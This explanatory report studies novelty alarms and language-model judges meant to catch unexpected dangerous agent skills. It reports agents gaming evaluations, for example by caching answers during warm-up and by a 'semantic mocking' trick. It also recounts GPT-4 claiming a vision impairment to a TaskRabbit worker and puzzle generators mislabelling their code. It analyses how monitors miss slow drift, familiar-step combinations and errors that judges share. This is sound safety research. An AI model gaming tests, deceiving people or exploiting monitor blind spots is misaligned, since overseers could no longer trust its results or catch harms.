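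The judge's precision can't be calculated from the written analysis, which gives the number of solutions still labeled novel after manual review (three out of 252, or 1.2%) but not the number the judge first called novel. The manual review also covered only the novel label, so it doesn't show how many novel solutions the judge had placed in other categories. The study does show that the researchers didn't trust a strict prompt and a frontier model alone to supply reliable novelty labels.

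If the method were used as a safety alarm, even the three confirmed cases would probably be false alarms. One agent designed an unusual circuit for comparing numbers, and another predicted video frames by tracking how the image moved. The third found a few bits that disable an image classifier when changed, but disabling the classifier was its assigned task.

The judge classified 16 other solutions (6.3%) as exploiting the evaluation, and GPT-5.5 produced eight of them. In one task, agents had to compare a million pairs of strings as fast as possible. One agent worked out how the test generated its "random" pairs, computed all the answers during the warm-up period and looked them up once timing began. Li and colleagues conclude that when agents depart from standard techniques, they are more likely to exploit a loophole than to produce a confirmed novel approach.

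This suggests that departures from routine are a good place to look for misconduct. But under the judge's instructions, exploiting the evaluation never counts as novel, however clever it is. The study kept these solutions because it had a separate category for them. A monitor that used only the study's novelty question would have discarded all 16.

One shortcut also spread through an agent's notes. After finishing one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote down a trick it called "semantic mocking" as a lesson for later. Like the calendar notes, the lesson looked like useful experience. In another task, speeding up a standard calculation, the model used it to store the answer during the warm-up and return it during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the calculation was no faster.

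### Which biases raise false alarms?

A lenient judge will raise false alarms when the developer asks whether a behavior is interestingly new, because it readily agrees. OMNI-EPIC's judge may have had this problem. If the developer instead asks whether an agent did anything wrong, a lenient judge will miss things because it gives agents the benefit of the doubt.

Studies of agent records differ on whether untrained judges flag too little or too much. In *TrajAD* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B caught 69% of faulty runs and another, Phi-3, caught only 28%, because both tended to accept the agent's actions as valid. On *OpenClawBench*, GPT-5.4 flagged far too much. The studies used different models, prompts and kinds of error, so a developer would have to test a judge on its own agents' records to see which error is more common.

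When GPT-4o compared photographs, it often chose whichever came second. If an alarm's prompt always puts the new behavior after its archived neighbors, a similar bias could make the new behavior seem more remarkable than it is. Asking the judge again with the order reversed, and flagging only when both answers agree, would remove many of these false alarms. It would also miss dangerous behaviors that the judge identifies in only one order.

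**Length.** Judges that compare answers often prefer the longer one. A long record also contains more details that could differ from the archive, so a judge may call it new for that reason alone. When a signal is averaged over the whole record, length can instead cause misses. Feng and colleagues found that their word-surprise signal worked poorly when only a few words in a conversation were unusual, because the rest of the conversation diluted them.

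A judge that is lenient toward its own developer's models, as GPT-5 was toward OpenAI's in the Petri tests, will mainly miss behavior it should flag. This leniency can also make other developers' agents look worse by comparison, which would give them more false alarms.

Occasional extreme errors can do as much damage as a steady bias. Feng and colleagues prompted a model to rate conversations from 0, for an extreme violation of its written rules, to 100, for full compliance. The model sometimes gave safe conversations very low ratings, so to keep false positives at 1%, the researchers had to flag only conversations rated even lower. At that threshold, the model caught 18.2% of the unfamiliar harms.

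### What fewer false alarms would cost

**Setting the threshold by review capacity.** A developer can raise the threshold until the detector produces no more flags than people have time to read. *LumiMAS* lets users set the threshold because some will accept more false alarms to catch more failures. Suppose reviewers can read only 50 flags instead of 204. If the detector's scores for harmless and dangerous behaviors follow two bell curves of equal width, sensitivity falls from 90% to about 77%, while precision rises only to about 8%. Reviewers read about three quarters fewer flags, and the detector misses, on average, fewer than one additional dangerous behavior in the 10,000. Real scores may overlap more at the extremes, which would increase the number missed.

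A budget also hides changes in risk. If the agents produce twice as many dangerous behaviors, an alarm with a budget of 50 flags will still send 50. To detect the increase, the developer would need to record how many behaviors exceeded the old threshold, even if nobody had time to read them all.

Reviewers could group similar flagged episodes and read a sample from each group instead of reading every episode. Suppose 160 of the 204 flags fall into 20 groups of eight, and the other 44 fit no group. A reviewer who reads one episode from each group and all 44 ungrouped ones reads 64 in total. But if a group contains one dangerous episode and seven harmless ones, the reviewer has only a one-in-eight chance of picking the dangerous one. Reading three from each group raises that chance to three in eight, but the reviewer must then read 104 episodes.

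Dropping the single flags would save even more time, but if two of the five dangerous behaviors occurred only once, sensitivity could not exceed 60%. Waiting for a repeat has a similar drawback, since the first case goes unread in the meantime. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes "waiting-time policies" in computer security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Waiting is easier to justify when agents are confined to a sandbox than when they can reach outside systems.

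**Asking separately about harm.** Most new behavior is harmless, so a good harm judge could remove most false alarms. The earlier calculation gave this second judge a sensitivity of 90%, which is close to what Feng and colleagues' classifier achieved on familiar harms. The classifier caught only 38.8% of unfamiliar harms, with a false-positive rate of 1% on familiar safe conversations. If the harm judge had those rates, it would leave about two false alarms and fewer than two real dangers. Precision would be close to 50%, but the pipeline as a whole would catch only 35% of the dangerous new behaviors.

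The loss comes from giving the harm judge a veto. Feng and colleagues instead add the scores:

$$S_{\text{combined}} = S_{\text{harm}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{novelty}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ was set to the largest value that didn't reduce the detection of familiar harms. A conversation can then be flagged for being very strange even if it seems only slightly harmful, or for being obviously harmful even if it is ordinary. This seems a better design for a safety alarm than a strict sequence of filters, although it was only seven percentage points more sensitive than the harm classifier alone.

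**Using several judges.** The table shows how many of the invented detector's 204 flags would remain after different second stages. Each judge keeps 90% of the flagged dangerous behaviors and 10% of the flagged harmless ones.

| Second stage | Dangerous behaviors found, out of 5 | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 200 | 2% |
| One judge | 4.1 | 20 | 17% |
| Two out of three independent judges must agree | 4.4 | 6 | 44% |
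| All three independent judges must agree | 3.3 | 0.2 | 94% |
| Three judges that always give the same answer | 4.1 | 20 | 17% |

A majority vote among three independent judges gives fewer false alarms and higher sensitivity than a single judge. Requiring all three to agree removes almost every false alarm but reduces overall sensitivity to 66%. If the judges always make the same mistakes, using three costs more than using one and gives the same results.

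The last case may be close to what happens in practice. Feng and colleagues trained five harm classifiers and used the highest of the five scores, hoping they would disagree about unfamiliar conversations. The classifiers' outputs were so similar that together they caught 37.1% of unfamiliar harms, slightly less than a single classifier. The two novelty signals helped because they measured something different. A developer would probably gain more from combining a harm judge, a distance measure and a count of repeats than from asking three language models the same question.

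A developer can fairly easily measure how often two judges raise the same false alarms by giving both the same few thousand harmless records. If each judge flags 10% and their mistakes are independent, about 1% of the records will get flags from both. If 6% do, the second judge is mostly repeating the first one's mistakes. To measure how often both miss the same dangers, the developer would need many dangerous examples, and there are none to collect for skills that nobody has anticipated.

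## Which dangerous skills would raise no flag?

An alarm built from novelty scores and foundation-model judges would probably miss a dangerous skill if the skill combines familiar steps, develops slowly, appears in no recorded episode, resembles nothing anyone has written about, or shows only across many agents, or if the judge makes the same mistakes as the agent. Misses are harder to study than false alarms because they leave nothing for a reviewer to read.

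*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts, 16 of them newly documented, of AI systems that surprised the people working on them. Somebody eventually noticed each surprise, so the collection shows what such behavior looks like but not how often it goes unnoticed.

### Familiar steps in a dangerous combination

A tokamak is a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. Dharna and colleagues recount how researchers trained a controller, by trial and error, to operate one. The controller kept the plasma stable, but it used coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists who ran the reactor were impressed, but asked the team not to use that strategy again in case something broke.

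An alarm that scored one command at a time might well not have gone off, since controllers routinely send current through coils. The danger came from using those coils for that job. A judge could also miss the danger if its prompt described combinations of known skills as boring, as OMNI's did.

Scoring whole episodes does not easily fix this, because there are too many possible sequences for an archive to cover. An agent with 50 familiar actions can produce more than 300 million different five-action sequences. A descriptor that preserves the exact order makes nearly every episode look new, while one that compresses the episode into a general summary may lose the dangerous combination.

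Recording what a sequence changed, such as strain on a machine, money spent, permissions gained or files left behind, probably works better. A strain gauge would have given a high reading whichever coils the controller used. Someone still has to decide what to measure, as with the broken wall in the maze. But there are fewer things worth protecting than ways to damage them, so a list of things to protect should go out of date more slowly than a list of hazards.

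### Changes too slow to notice

Suppose the office agents add a comment to every expense claim. Over eight weeks, the comment changes from "Total checked, receipts attached" to "The checker only reads the total, so skip the receipts." Each week's wording is 0.1 from the previous week's, always in the same direction. The score again uses three nearest neighbors and a threshold of 0.35. The archive starts with several copies of the original comment.

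The table compares an archive that takes in each week's comment with one that the developer froze at the start. The numbers are invented.

| Week | Score with a growing archive | Score with a frozen archive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 (flag) |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.80 (flag) |

With the growing archive, the nearest neighbors from week 3 onward are always the last three versions, at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The score stays at 0.20 however far the comment moves from where it began. In general, if each step has size $d$ and the score uses $k$ neighbors, the score settles at

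$$\frac{d + 2d + \dots + kd}{k} = \frac{d\,(k+1)}{2}$$

With $k = 3$, a skill that drifts in steps smaller than 0.175 stays below the threshold indefinitely. Using more neighbors helps because the score then includes distances to older versions. With $k = 15$, steps of 0.1 would eventually score 0.8. But if many agents write the same comment each week and the archive stores 15 copies of every version, all 15 neighbors lie at a distance of 0.1 and the score drops to 0.1.

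Raising the threshold makes slow change even harder to catch. In one of Dharna and colleagues' accounts, Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had stored. The agent stopped exploring and stayed near animated water and flowers, which kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the novelty threshold, and the agent moved on. Raising an alarm's threshold would likewise reduce false alarms from random variation, but it would also let a skill change in larger steps without raising a flag.

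The best reply is the frozen archive, which flags the comment in week 4. Since a frozen archive goes out of date, the developer would also need newer versions, but could show reviewers each comment's distance from both the first version and the latest. A reviewer who sees only that the week 8 comment is 0.1 from last week's might approve it without much thought. Seeing that it is also 0.8 from the original, with the two texts side by side, would make the reviewer more likely to notice that the meaning has reversed.

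### Skills that no recorded episode contains

An alarm based on what agents did can't detect a skill they have but haven't had occasion to use. Dharna and colleagues retell an early safety test of GPT-4, in which researchers gave the model a budget and access to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs. When a website blocked the model with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, a researcher suggested hiring someone to solve it. The worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot. It answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

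The researchers did much of the work, including clicking the links, but GPT-4 came up with the excuse itself. A record of the same model summarizing documents would contain no sign that it could invent one.

A developer therefore needs to search for hidden abilities as well as run the alarm. ACD is the closest existing tool, but its tasks are single exchanges, so none would have given GPT-4 a worker to persuade. Lu and colleagues suggest future extensions that use more complex agent tasks and several scientist models together.

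Developers can also reuse old tests. Lu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the task families from GPT-4o's own run, without changing the instructions or scoring. A developer could likewise run every stored test on each new version of an agent, so that a skill acquired between versions shows up as a newly passed test. But a capable agent might conceal a skill, so a failed test is only weak evidence that the skill is absent.

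### Behavior that nobody has described

A judge trained on human writing may have little basis for assessing a behavior that has no precedent in text. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments from standard laboratory parts to search for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles of light. Krenn believed the parts he had allowed could produce entanglement in at most nine dimensions, but a week later the program had found an arrangement that produced it in ten.

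Krenn and his adviser needed days of discussion to understand the program's design. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that nobody had connected with this kind of entanglement. A language model reading a list of crystals and beam splitters would have found no text explaining why the arrangement mattered, and could easily have dismissed it as another random layout.

However, Krenn had thought nine was the absolute limit, so a result of ten was a warning even without an explanation. This suggests that one could list outcomes that should be impossible and flag any that occur. Another team in Dharna and colleagues' collection studied a simulated two-legged robot and assumed that its feet had to touch the ground sometimes. When the team removed a rule that ended each episode once the robot fell, it learned to slide along on its hips with almost no foot contact. A check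 for zero foot contact would have caught this even if nobody had a name for the movement.

But someone has to state the assumption first. Dharna and colleagues argue that the most critical failures often come from assumptions so obvious that people forget to write them down, such as not running a reactor at its breaking point. A language model could draft a list of assumptions for each new environment, but it would probably favor ones that people have already written about.

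A detector that lacks a concept for some type of behavior can miss a large share of events. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) audits automatic detectors that label the behavior of AI agents. One type of behavior that the detection rule couldn't represent made up between 10% and 85% of the fault events the audit could classify.

### When the judge makes the agent's mistakes

An office agent might wrongly conclude that small expenses don't need receipts because much of its training text describes companies with that rule. A judge trained on similar text may make the same assumption and see nothing unusual. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents that judges marking other models' answers tend to accept a wrong answer when they would have given the same one.

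Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses and measured how often they made errors on the same pairs. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, together they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges built on small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93% on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Those three judges were worth only 1.4.

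To see what this means for misses, take two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, that rises to about 4.8%:

$$p^2 + \bar\rho\, p(1-p) = 0.08^2 + 0.56 \times 0.08 \times 0.92 \approx 0.048$$

Choosing judges from different companies may not solve this. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar, so the problem may get worse. A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, which scores text against given criteria.

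Mixing strong and weak judges looks more promising. The error correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. On a safety dataset, a majority vote of the mixed group was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three frontier judges from different companies. But on a general dataset, those three were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group. The judges were comparing pairs of responses, so these figures may not carry over to records of agents.

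A search can also find weaknesses that an agent and its judge share. Researchers on the Rainbow Teaming project generated prompts to make a language model respond unsafely, and used a classifier to score the responses. According to Dharna and colleagues, some prompts became so unusual that they confused both the model and the classifier, which started marking safe responses as unsafe. Similar confusion could also make a classifier mark unsafe responses as safe. The researchers switched to a judge that compared responses instead of scoring them, and it was harder to fool.

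The most independent check may be one that uses no language model. In the receipts example, a program that counts attached receipts would find the problem even if every judge shared the agent's mistake.

### Patterns spread across many agents

In a training method called PAIRED, one agent sets tasks for two learners and is rewarded when the first does much better than the second. This is meant to produce tasks that are difficult but possible. Its designers tried a version in which the task-setter controlled physical forces on a simulated robot. The task-setter appeared to detect which learner it was facing, then made the task easier for the first and applied stronger forces to the second. The designers never fully established how it told the learners apart.

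A monitor that read each episode separately would have seen one robot moving easily and another struggling, which is common in training. Only comparing the two would have shown that the task-setter was treating them differently. The agents that attacked Hugging Face posed a similar problem on a larger scale, since each agent's transcript showed only its own part of the campaign.

Comparing every agent with every other quickly takes a lot of computation. The roughly 1,200 agents on the ExploitGym message board form about 719,000 pairs. It takes less computation to keep a record for each shared object, such as a calendar, folder or package cache, of who wrote to it and who later read it. The monitor can then compare the object's recent activity with its past activity. In July's incident, the cache's record would have shown hundreds of agents adding directories and reading one another's.

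This works only for channels that somebody thought to record. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search was supposed to design electronic circuits that generate a steady signal. One circuit instead acted as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The channel was the air in the laboratory, which nobody would have included on a list of shared objects.

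### Three documented surprises as test cases

Nobody ran a novelty alarm on the systems in Dharna and colleagues' collection, so the three cases below are analyses of how the signals might have responded.

On move 37 of a 2016 game, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line of the board. Go players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line, and some thought the program's operator had made an error. AlphaGo won the game, and players have since adopted the idea.

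If the descriptor were the whole board, the alarm would flag Move 37 along with many ordinary moves, because most positions in the middle of a Go game are new. If the descriptor recorded only the type of move and the line it was played on, Move 37 would stand out. A judge familiar with Go would probably also label it new. The false alarm would be easy to dismiss at the harm question, because a strange Go move is harmless.

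**The hallucinating game agent.** Researchers trained an agent to play *NetHack*, a game set in a dungeon, and find a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between levels 4 and 9. The agent succeeded an unprecedented 40% of the time, and the researchers read its recordings to see how. It had stayed on level 1, where it killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold. This made its character hallucinate, so other monsters kept changing their appearance at random. When one next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the program recorded a success.

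A descriptor based on the deepest level reached would have missed this, because plenty of unsuccessful agents also stay on level 1. A descriptor that recorded game events would probably have flagged the first case, but the trick would soon have counted as normal as the archive grew. A judge given the summary "found the Oracle" would have classified the run as an ordinary success. If the summary had included the level, the judge could have flagged that the Oracle doesn't live there.

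The success rate alerted the researchers. A sudden improvement on a task that earlier agents mostly failed is easy to detect, but neither a novelty score nor a model of interestingness measures it. Earlier algorithms in the same environment had not found the trick, so their clean records were weak evidence of what a stronger agent would do.

ACES is a system that produces varied programming puzzles. One language model writes a puzzle to fit a target set of skills, and another reads the code and labels the skills it requires. These labels determine the puzzle's place in an archive. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments saying that its code needed advanced skills, even though the code was simple and unrelated to those skills. The second model copied these claims into its labels, so the archive filled with puzzles that varied only in their labels.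 Dharna and colleagues describe this as lying, although the first model may have been restating the target in its instructions.

A novelty score based on the labels would have been high for puzzle after puzzle, while a score based on the code alone would have been low. A judge that read the comments would probably also have rated the puzzles as novel. The problem is that the labels don't match the code, which a monitor could detect only by comparing the two scores.

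| Case | Novelty score | Judge | Harm question | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | High | New | No harm | False alarm, quickly dismissed |
| *NetHack* agent | Low for level reached, high at first for events | Depends on whether the summary gives the level | No harm in a game, but it exploits the scoring | Miss, unless the record includes events |
| ACES | High for labels, low for code | New, if it reads the comments | No direct harm | Many flags, none for the real problem |

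The ACES researchers solved their problem by hiding the comments from the labeler. In the office pipeline, the judge could first label the agent's action log with its explanations removed, then read the explanations. The judge would still need to see the calendar notes, because writing them is the behavior in question, but it should treat their text as evidence of what the agent wrote, not of what it did.

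### Measuring misses on purpose

A developer could test the alarm by **hiding a known category**. They could remove cybersecurity from the hazard list, along with any examples of it in the archive and the judge's prompt, and then run the alarm on recordings that include break-ins. The results would show how many break-ins raise a flag, how many end up in the same group, and whether reviewers give that group a sensible name. Feng and colleagues similarly tested whether classifiers could detect kinds of bad behavior left out of training, but they didn't test whether anyone could rediscover and name the categories.

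This test is easier than detecting a truly unfamiliar skill, because the judge was trained on a great deal of text about hacking, and removing a word from a list doesn't undo that training. A good result would therefore overstate how well the judge detects unfamiliar skills. Poor performance even on this easier test would be a serious warning.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark in which a search divides possible solutions into many niches and must find good solutions in some target niches without ever finding one in a set of forbidden niches. The search receives both lists of niches. A developer could adapt the benchmark to test a monitor by keeping the forbidden list secret from the monitor and counting how many forbidden niches the search enters without raising a flag.

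A developer can test the alarm by planting a known skill. They train a copy of an agent to do something harmless but unusual, mix its episodes with ordinary ones, and count how many of the planted episodes the alarm misses. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if the alarm catches all of 30 planted episodes, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence.

*EnvOS* (2026) reports a related test of a system that checks evidence about agents using computers. An AI agent from outside the project's pipeline designed the cases. The system accepted 12 of 39 planted corruptions (31%) as clean and wrongly rejected 3 of 16 valid controls. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 19% and 46%. Not all of the other 27 corruptions counted as correct detections, because the system could also fail to reach a verdict. The expected answer was in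 dispute in 19 cases, and such disputes are likely with unfamiliar agent behavior too.

A miss rate also depends on search effort. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested an AI auditor on code with 110 known defects. The auditor missed 57 of them in all 20 readings. Forty readings across six model families reduced that number to 32. Most of the original misses involved behavior the specification left undetermined, much as a hazard list leaves unmatched behavior undetermined.

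To measure the detection delay for each planted or later-discovered skill, the developer can count the episodes between its first appearance and its first flag. If every occurrence has an independent 20% chance of raising a flag, the first flag comes at the fifth occurrence on average, and within 14 occurrences about 95% of the time. That may be soon enough for calendar notes but not for an attack that has to succeed only once. If the alarm systematically misses the behavior, the occurrences aren't independent and the flag may never come.

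Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system in which something failed while every automatic check passed. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the system's output caught about 70% of them. Wu examined 15 incidents in detail and found that the existing checks would have prevented none of them, although checks written afterwards would block 87% from happening again.

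These were faults in one system, not dangerous skills, and Wu classified them with the help of the AI model that also drafted the paper. The study includes only incidents that somebody found, so it may be missing the longest delays. Its most practical lesson is that the checks themselves need testing. Wu discovered that 67 of them had been running empty commands for months, and now breaks the system deliberately to confirm that each check works. A developer should test an alarm the same way before treating a week without alerts as a good sign.

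### Estimating how much remains unseen

Reviewers can also estimate how often they will meet a category they haven't seen before. The method dates from 1953, when the statistician I. J. Good published work that he had done with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. If $n$ is the number of behaviors reviewed and $f_1$ is the number that are the only example of their category, then

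$$P(\text{next behavior belongs to a new category}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose reviewers sort 500 behaviors into categories, and 12 of the categories contain only one behavior. The chance that the next behavior belongs to a new category is about $12/500$, or 2.4%. This is because when many categories have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all.

A related method, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the number of unseen categories. If $f_1$ categories have appeared exactly once and $f_2$ exactly twice, at least about $f_1^2 / (2f_2)$ have not appeared yet. With 12 seen once and 6 seen twice, at least about 12 are still unseen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to categories that have appeared but too rarely for a system to handle them reliably.

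The 2.4% is an imprecise estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds for any mix of categories. With 500 behaviors and 95% confidence, the bound is about 23 percentage points in either direction. The actual error may be much smaller, but reviewers would have to sort about 64,000 behaviors to guarantee an error of at most two points.

The estimate also depends on how behaviors are named. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that if paraphrases count as separate items, too many items seem to occur only once. If three of the 12 single cases are the same calendar habit under different names, the estimate falls to $9/500$, or 1.8%. Categories that are too broad make the estimate too low, because a new behavior can be counted under an existing label such as "leaving notes".

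The 500 behaviors should be a random sample of everything the agents did. If reviewers use only flagged behaviors, the estimate leaves out the kinds that the alarm misses. Even with a random sample, the estimate counts harmless new categories together with dangerous ones.

Open-ended training breaks the main assumption that every behavior is an independent draw from the same fixed mix. Agents copy one another, so their behaviors aren't independent, and training keeps changing the mix. Suppose the developer gives the agents email for the first time the week after the estimate, and 10% of their behavior involves it. At least 10% of behaviors now belong to categories that reviewers have never seen, which is more than four times the estimate, and nothing in the first 500 behaviors could have revealed this.

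The estimate can still help detect such a change. If the mix had stayed the same, about 12 of the next 500 behaviors would belong to categories missing from the first 500. If reviewers find 50, either the agents have changed or the first estimate was far too low. In both cases, the developer should review a larger sample before continuing training.
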